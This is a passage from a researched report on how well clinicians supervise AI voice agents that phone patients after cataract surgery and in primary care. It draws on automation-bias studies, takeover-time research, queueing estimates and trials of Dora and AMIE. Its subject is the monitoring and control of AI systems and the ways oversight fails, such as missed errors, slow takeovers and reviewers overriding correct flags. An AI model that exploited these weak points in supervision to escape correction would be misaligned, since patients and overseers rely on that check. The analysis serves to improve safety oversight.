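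Explaining the AI's advice has had mixed results. In the Milan study, heatmaps showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI roughly halved both error rates, to about 17% or 18%. However, every reader did the heatmap round last, on mammograms they had already seen twice, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared formats for GPT-4's advice among 101 American radiologists, who diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those without AI. A bare diagnosis or a ranked list of five did not significantly improve accuracy. When the list's first entry was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for wrong advice in the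 other formats.

The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is uncertain. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned in steps, and the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the formats were equally correct. A separate analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations or of displaying the AI's confidence across their experiments.

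Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and may have found out why. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people got both, the combinations tended to do better (0.30), but the uncertainty range includes no gain. Explanations are hard to use if you never learn which ones were wrong. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways.

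Call reviewers usually get no such feedback, and it is hard to learn from an outcome they hear about a month later. A clinic could have reviewers practise on old calls with known outcomes and tell them what happened to the patient as soon as they make each decision.

The best recent result for an uncertainty display comes from a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. Some also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

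The light didn't depend on ChatGPT's own confidence, which is sensible because models are bad at recognising their own errors. But other models may spot a planted error more easily than a natural one. As with Hippocratic AI's checkers, three models that read the same faulty transcript can all give the call a green light, and the reviewer will be more reassured than before. For calls, a button that plays the audio of each answer might help more, because ten seconds of audio is easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify.

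### Does reliance erode skill?

A reviewer can correct an AI only if she can still do the job herself. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

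If the AI caused that drop, it did so very quickly, in endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Critics offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so the endoscopists may have been tired or rushed. The patients could also have differed between the two periods, though the drop remained after adjustment for their age and sex. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so it can't establish which explanation is right. Its results are a good reason to measure clinicians' skill, but only weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

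The loss might not matter much to patients whose endoscopist always has the AI switched on, but it matters more in a supervision scheme, because the clinic relies on the supervisor's unaided judgement. A nurse who has read a thousand reports with "Pass" or "Fail" at the top may slowly stop forming her own view of what a patient said, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators. The clinic can check for this with little extra work by hiding the AI's verdict on a random sample of reports each month and comparing the nurse's decisions with those of a colleague who has listened to the whole calls.

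## Can one person supervise many calls and take over in time?

An operator who takes over a live call has to catch up while the patient waits, and she may have other calls to watch, whereas a clinician reviewing a report can take as long as the case needs. Amigo gives no figures for how quickly its operators join or respond. To estimate their speed, one has to time each part of a takeover separately and use research on drivers, robots and heart monitors.

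### From the alert to the first word

The operator has to notice the alert, open the call, connect, work out what is going on, decide to step in, and speak. The timeline below follows Amigo's September version, which requires a phone connection and a confirmation step. It covers a fast case, where she is at her desk with the phone in reach, and a slow one, where she is finishing something else.

| Step | Fast | Slow | Basis for the times |
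|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert and open the call | 5 s | 30 s | Assumed |
| Answer the phone and join | 8 s | 20 s | Assumed (Amigo documents the step but not its length) |
| Read enough to understand the call | 19 s | 76 s | Calculated from reading speeds measured elsewhere |
| Decide, and confirm the takeover | 3 s | 15 s | Assumed (Amigo documents the confirmation but not its length) |
| Start speaking | 1 s | 5 s | Assumed |
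| Total | 36 s | 2 min 26 s | |

The reading times are based on Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies, which found that people silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. If the patient and the agent together speak 150 words a minute, an operator would need 19 seconds to read the last half-minute of a call and 76 seconds to read the last two minutes. The 19-second figure is within the 10 to 30 seconds that Hall guessed a reviewer would need. An operator could save a few seconds by reading while her phone rings.

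Many of these figures are guesses, and a clinic should replace them with its own measurements. Still, understanding the call takes more than half the time in both columns, so a clearer transcript might help more than a faster phone connection.

The only durations Amigo documents are those of its silence timers, which hang up on an unresponsive caller after about 70 seconds. If a patient faints and an alert goes out immediately, the fast operator speaks before the call ends, but the slow one is more than a minute too late.

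The woman with the flashes might be off the line even sooner. The agent asks about five things, and flashing lights are the fourth, so after she says "I think I'm just tired" it has only floaters left to ask about. She says no, the agent thanks her, and the call could be over in half a minute, before even the fast operator has spoken. A clinic can prevent this with a simple rule that the agent must not end a call while an escalation is open.

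An operator who is already in listen mode needs only the last two steps, which take 4 seconds in the fast case and 20 in the slow one. But she can listen to only one call at a time.

### Why operators start behind

People who have been watching a machine do a job are often slow to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and attribute much of it to a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

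*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested how well people take over when an automated system fails. Participants made decisions in a navigation task with help from an expert system, an older kind of AI that works from stored rules. The system's control over the decisions varied across five levels, from none to full. The system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

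People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand. They also understood the situation less well, though they had picked up the basic facts about as well. Keeping some control reduced these effects. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who doesn't have to make the decision has less reason to work out what the facts mean.

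A nurse could have the same trouble with the cataract call. She might be able to repeat that the patient sees something in the evenings and feels tired without having connected this to the retina. An operator who joins from a queue is probably worse off than the participants, who had at least been present from the beginning.

More automation doesn't always reduce awareness, though. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people run a simulated control task with different parts automated. When the computer chose among the options, people had higher situation awareness and a lower workload. They recovered from failures less well when the computer had also been carrying out the actions. A voice agent both chooses what to say and says it.

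Operators can also lose track of what the automation is doing. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, cite an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. A supervisor on a call could make the equivalent mistake by giving urgent advice while still muted, or by making a remark to a colleague that the patient can hear. Amigo's confirmation step should make the second mistake less likely, but preventing the first requires a very clear sign on the screen.

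A listening operator could stay mentally active by filling in the patient's answers herself, without seeing the agent's version until the end. She would have to decide, for example, whether "a little in the evenings" counts as a yes. This seems worth trying, but she could do it for only one call at a time, so a small team couldn't cover many calls as vendors intend.

### Takeover times in cars

Most measurements of takeover come from research on self-driving cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators. Takeover time was measured from an alert, or from a visible danger, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave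 drivers a 60-second countdown.

Drivers took over in an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with low urgency. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, and having taken over once before in the experiment cut the time by about 1 second. Alerts that used sound or vibration cut it by 1.41 seconds compared with purely visual ones, though this estimate comes from five or fewer studies. This slightly supports using an alert sound, which Amigo's September documentation doesn't mention.

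A second or two makes little difference to a takeover that lasts a minute. A bigger problem with applying these figures elsewhere is that they cover only the time to the driver's first action. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people then drove, and they cite studies in which drivers under pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered hard enough to be dangerous. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to stabilise the car's position on the road, so by that measure the first response was only a small part of regaining control.

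A nurse taking over a call makes her first response when she says "Hello, this is the nurse," but she doesn't have competent control until she knows what the patient reported, what the agent said and what remains to be asked.

The nurse has some advantages over a driver taking over a car. A car keeps moving, but a patient will usually wait while the nurse reads the notes. The patient can also explain what happened, and the nurse can phone back if she joins too late. But a driver who looks up can normally see the danger ahead, whereas the nurse has missed the remark about flashes and must find it in the transcript or ask the patient. The driver has also been in the car the whole time, while the nurse is new to the call. The car studies are therefore a poor guide to how many seconds a phone takeover needs. They are better evidence that measuring response time to the first word will make operators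 look more ready than they are.

### How many calls at once

In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists who worked on robots, proposed a formula for fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run. The formula uses neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long a person must then spend on it before leaving it alone again.

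fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an AI agent can handle a call for 9 minutes before it needs the operator, who then spends 1.5 minutes on the call. While that call runs by itself, she has time for 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 others, so she can supervise 7 calls in total.

This is an upper limit, because it requires that the operator is never idle and that each call needs her just as she finishes with the last. If calls need her at random times instead, some will have to wait, even if the averages stay the same. The table comes from a standard queueing model with one operator and a fixed number of calls, in which both times vary widely around their averages. The last column adds half a minute to each interaction for switching between calls.

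| Calls per operator | Chance that she is busy when a call needs her | Average wait | Average wait with 30 s of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 13 s | 22 s |
| 3 | 28% | 29 s | 50 s |
| 4 | 41% | 49 s | 1 min 26 s |
| 5 | 53% | 1 min 14 s | 2 min 13 s |
| 7 | 74% | 2 min 23 s | 4 min 23 s |

With seven calls, three in four requests find the operator busy. These waits come before she even begins to deal with the call. If the clinic wants the average wait to stay under 30 seconds, she can handle three calls, or only two once switching takes half a minute. Switching also lowers the ceiling itself, to 9 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5.5, or five whole calls. (The Erlang formulas used earlier for staffing answer a different question, because they treat escalations as arriving at a steady rate from a large number of calls.)

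Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied this problem for people who control several drones, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). When they included the time that drones spend waiting for their operator, the predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness, where the operator hadn't realised that a drone needed her. This kind of waiting cut capacity by 36% even when a highly automated system left operators only the exceptions, which is close to what voice-agent vendors propose. Reducing seven calls by the same proportions would leave between two and four. This is only an illustration, because supervising drones differs from supervising patient calls, but the result is close to the figures in the table.

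A more basic problem with applying fan-out to calls is that a supervisor may not notice when the agent needs help. Anyone looking at a robot stuck against a wall can tell that its neglect time is up, but a call gives no such sign when the agent has mistakenly accepted a patient's "I'm just tired." A clinic that measures neglect time by how often the agent asks for help will therefore overestimate it, and by that measure an agent that never asked would have infinite fan-out.

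### Watching many heart monitors

Hospitals already ask one person to watch over many patients. In cardiac telemetry, sensors send patients' heart rhythms to a central station, where a nurse or technician called a monitor watcher watches for dangerous changes and alerts the ward staff. Some smaller hospitals give the job to intensive care nurses who also care for their own patients, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. Each watcher may monitor from 16 to 72 patients, according to a trial record on MedPath.

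*Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) is the closest thing to an experiment on how many calls one operator can watch. The researchers assigned 42 telemetry technicians and nurses to monitor 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a laboratory for four hours. The screens showed real heart recordings, plus one simulated patient who went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Participants also had to document events and make phone calls, as they would at work.

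The more patients people monitored, the longer they took to report the fibrillation. The group with 48 patients missed the goal of reporting it in under 20 seconds significantly more often than every other group. Performance on the less critical events declined too.

Because the trial was randomised, the extra patients probably caused the delay. But its 42 participants were split across five patient loads, with only eight or nine in each, so the trial can't establish that a load of 40 patients is safe. It could easily have failed to detect a modest rise in missed goals between 16 and 40 patients.

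The direction of the effect applies to phone calls too, and it appeared in trained staff whose main job was watching. The numbers don't apply, because a watcher can glance across dozens of traces in a few seconds and ventricular fibrillation has a distinctive shape, whereas a conversation takes time to follow and the danger sign may be a single vague sentence. An operator would surely reach her limit well below 48 calls, but no one can estimate that limit from this trial.

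#### Evidence from working hospitals

*Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time* (Segall, Joines and colleagues, 2022) measured responses to simulated heart emergencies in six units at three hospitals. It timed the people watching the monitors in 62 simulations and the ward staff in 128. Responses were faster when the watchers sat on the same unit as the patients and slower when the nurses felt they had more work, but experience made no difference.

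Responses were also faster when an intermediary passed the message from the watcher to the nurse, even though this adds a step. Perhaps the intermediary knew which nurse was free. The hospitals also differed in other ways, and the researchers had limited ability to separate these factors. Still, a clinic could try having a coordinator assign escalated calls, so that operators don't all have to watch the same queue and guess who will answer.

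At Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients over 551 hours. Nurses with one patient typically responded to an alarm in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for nurses with more than one. They responded to alarms for potentially lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes, so they were sorting alarms by importance. Response times were 15% longer with each additional hour of a shift. The study was observational, and children who have their own nurse may be sicker, which would also lead the nurse to respond faster.

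The Cleveland Clinic offers the best support for the vendors' case for a small team. It says about a dozen people monitor more than a thousand heart patients. An algorithm picks out the few who may need a closer look, and a technician checks the chart, rhythm and vital signs before phoning the ward. The clinic reports that the unit sent 410,534 notifications about 99,048 patients in its first 13 months, or roughly 43 an hour.

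So one team can watch many patients when software does the sorting, but how well this works is less clear. Cardiovascular Business reports that the unit gave accurate notification for 79% of the events in which a patient's heart rhythm or rate had changed shortly before staff called the emergency team. About one in five of these events had no accurate warning, even though the signal was electrical and the technicians had no other job. The study had no randomised comparison, so it can't show whether ward nurses alone would have done better or worse.

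Relias Media's *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?* describes an older study of a 26-bed cardiac unit that had a nurse watching the monitors for nine months and no dedicated watcher for another nine. Each period included nearly 1,200 patients, and rates of death, transfer to critical care and ventricular fibrillation did not differ significantly. This suggests that a person whose only job is to watch won't necessarily change what happens to patients, though such events are rare and the study could have missed a modest benefit.

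### What could make takeovers faster or better

Giving each operator fewer calls is the remedy with the best evidence. Segall and colleagues' 2015 trial directly supports it for heart monitors, the Philadelphia study is consistent with it, and queueing calculations lead to the same conclusion. Vendors have less reason to recommend it than any other remedy, because it reduces the savings from automation.

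Amigo offered no test of its claim that operators could read its AI briefing in seconds, but medicine does have evidence on briefings between people. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced a fixed structure for junior doctors handing over patients at nine hospitals. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, though other changes may have contributed because the study was a before-and-after comparison. The spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient, much the same as before.

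Those handovers ended with the incoming doctor summarising what she had heard, so her colleague could correct it. An operator can do the same with the patient in perhaps 15 seconds: "I understand you've been feeling tired in the evenings. Is there anything else you've noticed?"

People read about 60% faster than they talk, so operators can get through a live transcript faster than a recording. This doesn't show that they understand the call better, and a transcript that is missing the word "flashes" will mislead them.

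Ranking a queue changes who waits but doesn't give operators more time. It is worthwhile if the ranking is right. The Cleveland unit shows that ranking can work at a large scale when the signal is good. Amigo's ranking doesn't help when the agent hasn't detected the problem.

Clinics could also put less effort into making operators fast and more into giving them time. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training car drivers and making sure they have enough time, rather than inventing new kinds of alert. On a call, the agent can give the operator more time by telling the patient that a nurse is joining and asking the patient to stay on the line.

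To find out whether any of this works, a clinic needs to time the steps separately. In *Remote Monitoring Is Only as Safe as Its Response Pathway*, Awan and Raza (2026) similarly ask doctors who monitor children's heart implants remotely to report the number of alerts, the share that are false and the time from alert to review. For calls, the clinic should look at the slowest takeovers as well as the average. Zhang and colleagues warn that averages in the driving studies leave out drivers who never reacted, and averages on an operator dashboard likewise leave out operators who never reacted.

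## What trials of supervised AI conversations with patients found

Research on drivers, drones and heart monitors is only indirect evidence of how well a clinician would supervise an AI agent talking to a patient. Two research teams have tried something much closer, in which a doctor followed every conversation live and could step in. Other researchers have had clinicians check the agent's calls afterwards.

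### What the live supervisors did

In *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024) tested Dora R1, an early version of Ufonia's cataract agent. They recruited 225 patients at hospitals in Oxford and London and included 202 in the analysis. Dora phoned each patient about four weeks after surgery and asked its usual questions about five symptoms. One of two ophthalmologists listened to each call and could take it over. The ophthalmologists couldn't see Dora's decisions. They recorded their own assessment of each symptom and decided whether the patient needed further review, and their decisions determined the patient's care. Both ophthalmologists were affiliated with Ufonia.

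The study plan by de Pennington, Mole and colleagues (2021), *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, let the ophthalmologist interrupt if the system failed, the patient struggled with it, or Dora hadn't collected enough information. The ophthalmologist would then ask the missing questions and hand the patient back to Dora for the rest of the call. Vendors now sell much the same kind of takeover and handback.

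Meinert and colleagues report that Dora completed 195 of the 202 calls (96.5%) autonomously. Of the other seven, three broke off while Dora was checking the patient's identity, two during the questions about symptoms and two later. The flowchart lists these calls as incomplete but doesn't give the number of takeovers. If "autonomously" means nobody stepped in, the ophthalmologists took over at most seven calls, and perhaps fewer, because some of the seven patients may have hung up.

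Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) counted interventions more carefully in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They studied Google's AMIE, a restricted version of which interviewed actors in the experiment described earlier. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. One of seven internal medicine physicians watched each chat on a video call through the patient's shared screen, with the physician's camera and microphone off.

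The physicians had instructions to stop a chat if they saw an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. They stopped none of the 100 chats.

The physicians did speak to three patients, during or at the end of the chat. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE for saying that the date of a past operation was still to come, which is the only reported correction of an AI error. The physicians were also supposed to correct any mistakes in the debrief they held after every chat, but the survey they then filled in covered safety interruptions, so small corrections may have gone uncounted.

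Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies. If a physician has to ask more questions to rule out an emergency, the AI's interview left a gap, even if she sees no need to stop the chat. Potential clinical harm was a reason for stopping, so a more cautious physician might have stopped the same chat, and the study would then have reported one safety stop instead of none.

Five of the seven physicians said in later interviews that they had helped some patients log in and share their screens, and then had mostly watched.

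### When the clinician and the software disagreed

In the first Dora study, the ophthalmologist and the software reached the same decision on 173 of the 195 completed calls:

| | Ophthalmologist: review | Ophthalmologist: discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Dora: review | 60 | 18 |
| Dora: discharge | 4 | 113 |

Treating the ophthalmologist as correct gives the headline results:

sensitivity = 60 ÷ (60 + 4) ≈ 94%

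specificity = 113 ÷ (113 + 18) ≈ 86%

A clinician phoned the four patients whom Dora would have discharged against the ophthalmologist's judgement, and none of them needed further review. Each of Dora's 18 extra referrals required a callback. Most disagreements arose because Dora misinterpreted or wrongly transcribed an answer, especially one such as "no, yes".

The ophthalmologists were also cautious. Of the 64 patients they wanted reviewed, only 23 needed to be seen in person after the callback, and 21 of those needed a change in their care. The 94% therefore measures how often Dora agreed with cautious ophthalmologists, not how often it identified patients who had a problem.

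The most encouraging result for the woman with the flashes is that Dora recognised flashing lights in all 18 patients whose ophthalmologist heard them report any. It recognised new floaters in 20 of 23 patients and a vision problem in only 8 of 12. (These counts follow from the published percentages and confidence intervals.) Meinert and colleagues suspect that a yes-or-no question about vision made it hard for patients to describe subtle problems. The symptom results also exclude 47 answers that Dora could not hear or understand. The ophthalmologists had the same difficulty with only ten.

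In *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested a Dutch version of Dora on 105 patients in Maastricht. Software translated the patients' answers into English for Dora and its replies into Dutch. A clinician judged recordings of the calls afterwards, without seeing Dora's decisions, but nobody supervised the calls live. The patients also had their usual follow-up, normally a clinician's phone call after one week and an examination after four.

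At one week, the two comparisons gave very different results:

| Who judged the patient | Patients | Needed attention | Of those, flagged by Dora | Dora's false alarms | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician listening to the recording | 100 | 44 | 44 | 12 | 79% |
| Clinician phoning the patient | 87 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 42% |

Dora's sensitivity was 100% in both rows. The second row's figure is based on a single patient, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 100%.

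Two differences probably contributed to the gap between 44 patients and one. A clinician who hears a recording cannot ask what the patient meant, so she has to treat a vague answer as a possible problem. The clinicians on the phone could ask, and they had the narrower task of deciding whether the patient's care had to change. A nurse in listen mode cannot ask either until she unmutes herself, so she may want to step in on many more calls than need her. That would take up her time, and the queueing calculations assume that she spends little time on each call.

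In the Dutch study, repeating a question also led to errors. Two patients told Dora about new floaters, but the software failed to capture their answers. It repeated the question, as designed, and both patients then said no, so Dora recorded that they had no floaters. Any fallback that asks patients to confirm something has the same weakness, because patients who have already answered may assume that their first answer was wrong.

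### Problems that neither of them noticed

When a supervisor's judgement is the standard, a problem that both the supervisor and the software miss counts as a correct decision by the software. Meinert and colleagues could partly check for such problems because they followed the patients' hospital records for up to three months after surgery. Of the 113 patients whom both Dora and the ophthalmologist had cleared, 11 later needed an unexpected change in their care, but these cases do not lower Dora's 94% sensitivity.

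A rough recalculation shows how much the choice of standard matters. Of the patients the ophthalmologists wanted reviewed, 21 needed a change in their care, and Dora apparently flagged all of them. Adding the 11 whom both had cleared brings the total to 32, of whom Dora flagged 21, or about two-thirds.

That figure makes Dora look worse than it was. Doctors found ten of the 11 problems at planned examinations, and Wanten and colleagues note that these patients had no symptoms or only mild ones they hadn't reported on the call. Five had inflammatory cells in the eye, which doctors often leave untreated when they cause no symptoms. Three had swelling at the centre of the retina, one had an eye that didn't focus as planned, and one had early clouding behind the new lens. The eleventh patient came to hospital with inflammation 44 days after the call. A phone call can't reveal a problem that causes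 no symptoms, though closer questioning might have brought out some of the mild symptoms.

The true number of missed problems may also be higher than 11. In London, all 37 patients whom Dora had cleared had some further review, and planned appointments led to unexpected changes for seven of them (19%). In Oxford, only 39 of 80 had a further review, and planned appointments led to unexpected changes for three of the 80 (4%). Some of that difference may be because doctors examined a smaller share of the patients in Oxford.

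The Dutch results at four weeks were similar. Dora and the clinician who judged the recordings both missed four patients (4.1%) who needed an unexpected change in their care. Three had inflammation but no symptoms, and one of these still had a fragment of the old lens in the eye. The fourth had double vision caused by the other eye. Wanten and colleagues conclude that Dora can replace a routine phone call but not the four-week examination. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* finds that the British results don't justify replacing conventional visits everywhere.

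A live supervisor may also miss things she hasn't been asked to record. In interviews after the first Dora study, most patients were content with the call, but one autistic participant had been "extremely distressed by the whole experience". The ophthalmologist could interrupt if a patient was struggling, but the form covered eye symptoms and the need for review, not distress.

### What happened to callbacks

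Based on early company research, De Pennington and colleagues expected Dora to spare about 80% of patients a follow-up by a clinician. Later studies found that it spared a smaller share. The largest of these, *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026), covers the next version, Dora R2, in routine use at two NHS trusts in 2022 and 2023. Several of its authors work for Ufonia.

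| Study | Calls compared | Cleared by Dora | Flagged by Dora | Flags that proved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First UK study | 195 | 117 (60%) | 78 | At least 21 (27%) |
| Dutch study, week one | 87 | 36 (41%) | 51 | 1 (2%) |
| Routine NHS use | 1,213 | 767 (63%) | 446 | 75 (17%) |

The studies used different standards for a correct flag, so the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable. In the Dutch study, Dora could have saved clinicians about four calls in ten, but they would still have phoned 51 patients to find one with a problem. In routine NHS use, a clinician phoned flagged patients within 48 hours and found a real concern in about one callback in six.

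These false alarms may be acceptable for scheduled callbacks, because a nurse can make the calls when she has time and a patient loses little by hearing that all is well. They would be much harder to handle if each flag brought an operator onto a live call, since at the Dutch rate an operator would join 59% of calls.

Unfinished calls were also more common in routine use, where 11% of the patients who answered didn't complete the call, compared with 3.5% in the first study. The earlier patients had agreed to take part in research, and researchers had screened out people with hearing or cognitive difficulties. The later service tried to exclude such patients too, but some were still on its list.

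Only 4 of the 767 patients whom the service had cleared needed an unexpected change in their care within two weeks. This is reassuring, but the figure is less precise than it looks because nobody examined all 767 to check that they were well. Only 120 had any further review at the two trusts in the three months after surgery, and Higham and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed patients who went elsewhere.

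### A correct warning that a human removed

The clearest documented case of supervision failing on an AI call involved one of those four patients. The patient told Dora that the eye was white and painless and that vision was good, but also asked about sensitivity to light. Dora flagged the call as a potential concern. Trained staff at Ufonia checked at least 10% of calls before the results went to the hospital, and one of them changed this call's label to "no concerns", but the patient had a fragment of lens left in the eye.

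The patient soon developed new symptoms and went to the hospital, as Dora's standard advice recommends. A clinician at the hospital also reads every report, but this one would have arrived with the wrong label. The human check had introduced that error, and in the most dangerous direction.

Here a person rejected a machine's good advice, perhaps because most of what the patient said was reassuring. Researchers who study automation bias usually worry about the opposite error, in which people follow bad advice. A reviewer who knows that five in six flags are false alarms has some reason to doubt the next one. Ufonia responded by changing its reviewer training and adding automated safety checks to the human ones.

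One case is not enough to tell whether such checks do more harm than good. That would require a count of every label that reviewers changed, along with each patient's outcome. In the meantime, a clinic could let one reviewer add a warning but require a second person to agree before anyone removes one.

Human review can also fail because the reviewer never reads the material. In the AMIE study, the clinicians who saw the patients were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand. They returned surveys for 60 appointments and said that for 16 of them they hadn't had a chance to read either document. Staff had to send the documents by email, which took time. A clinic that relies on a later reviewer to catch mistakes should record whether that person opened the documents.

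### How much an absence of stops can prove

Brodeur and colleagues' 100 chats without a safety stop are good news, but they don't show that stops are never necessary. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the conversations are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no stops in *n* conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

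(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 100 conversations, the limit is about 3%, so a service with the same true rate could need to stop up to 3,000 of every 100,000 conversations.

| Conversations in a row without a stop | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
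| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same reasoning applies to Dora. It recognised flashing lights in 18 British patients and, at one week, in 24 Dutch patients, and missed none that the clinician had heard. With 42 patients, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7%. Dora also discharged four patients wrongly in the ophthalmologist's view, but none of them needed further care. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few cases, but an exact calculation shows that the true share of such patients who need further care could be as high as 53%.

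These limits also assume that the supervisor notices every problem. If she notices only a share *s* of them, the limit on the true rate of problems becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

If a supervisor who notices half the problems stops none of 100 conversations, the upper limit on the problem rate is 6%. A larger trial with no stops would lower that limit, but it would not show what share of problems the supervisor notices, because a supervisor who noticed none would also report no stops.

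To measure *s*, researchers need to know where the problems are. None of these teams planted errors the way the airport software plants pictures of weapons. But Brodeur and colleagues had other physicians grade the transcripts later, which gives some indication of what a live supervisor might miss. The graders found the questions about past illnesses inadequate in two chats, about family history in four and about medication in one. The supervisors made three remarks, none of them about these subjects. The gaps may have been harmless, and the supervisors weren't grading the interviews, but omissions are the errors that earlier research suggests they would miss.

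The supervisors also had nearly ideal working conditions. Each watched one conversation at a time. The seven physicians in Boston averaged about 14 chats each over seven months. The Dora calls lasted less than seven and a half minutes on average, so the two ophthalmologists listened for about 25 hours between them, spread over months. They also had to write down a judgement on every symptom, which probably helped keep them attentive. The trials didn't test how well a nurse can supervise several calls at once, three hours into a shift, when the agent hasn't made a mistake all week.

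The patients were also relatively easy cases. Clinic staff ruled out emergencies before inviting anyone to talk to AMIE. The researchers excluded patients with mental health complaints or known pregnancies, and required participants to have a laptop or desktop computer. No patient in the study needed to go to an emergency department, so Brodeur and colleagues say AMIE's ability to handle such a case with real patients remains unstudied.

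Even this screening let through two of the 114 patients who started a chat wanting help with something the study excluded, one with a pregnancy-related matter and the other with a mental health problem. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the clinic's records didn't match what the patient wanted to talk about. Neither is among the 100 completed chats. A public phone line would also get callers like these, and its results would have to include them.

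Patients also knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this may have improved the results, for example by discouraging people from challenging AMIE with things they read online. It could also have worsened the results if patients held back embarrassing information. People may behave differently on calls where the operator listens without telling them.

Other services have humans check the AI's messages after they go out. Brodeur and colleagues describe two, both of which reported low rates of intervention. Physicians rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, within 15 minutes. Staff monitored all the responses of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contacted patients if a response was inappropriate or a patient seemed to be in danger. A correction 15 minutes later can work in a text chat, where the patient sees it below the original mistake, but a patient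 on the phone would have hung up by then, and someone would have to call them back.

The Dora results also come from an older kind of software, which sorted each answer into one of a fixed set of meanings and followed rules about what to ask next. It could misunderstand a patient but could hardly improvise. Sevgi and colleagues describe a forthcoming trial at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London in which a large language model will hold the conversation in ten languages. The trial will keep the fixed rules for Pass and Fail and the clinicians' review of the reports, and Ufonia staff will check the quality and safety of the conversations. It should therefore show more about how such an agent performs when clinicians check its work than about whether a nurse can correct a problem during the call.
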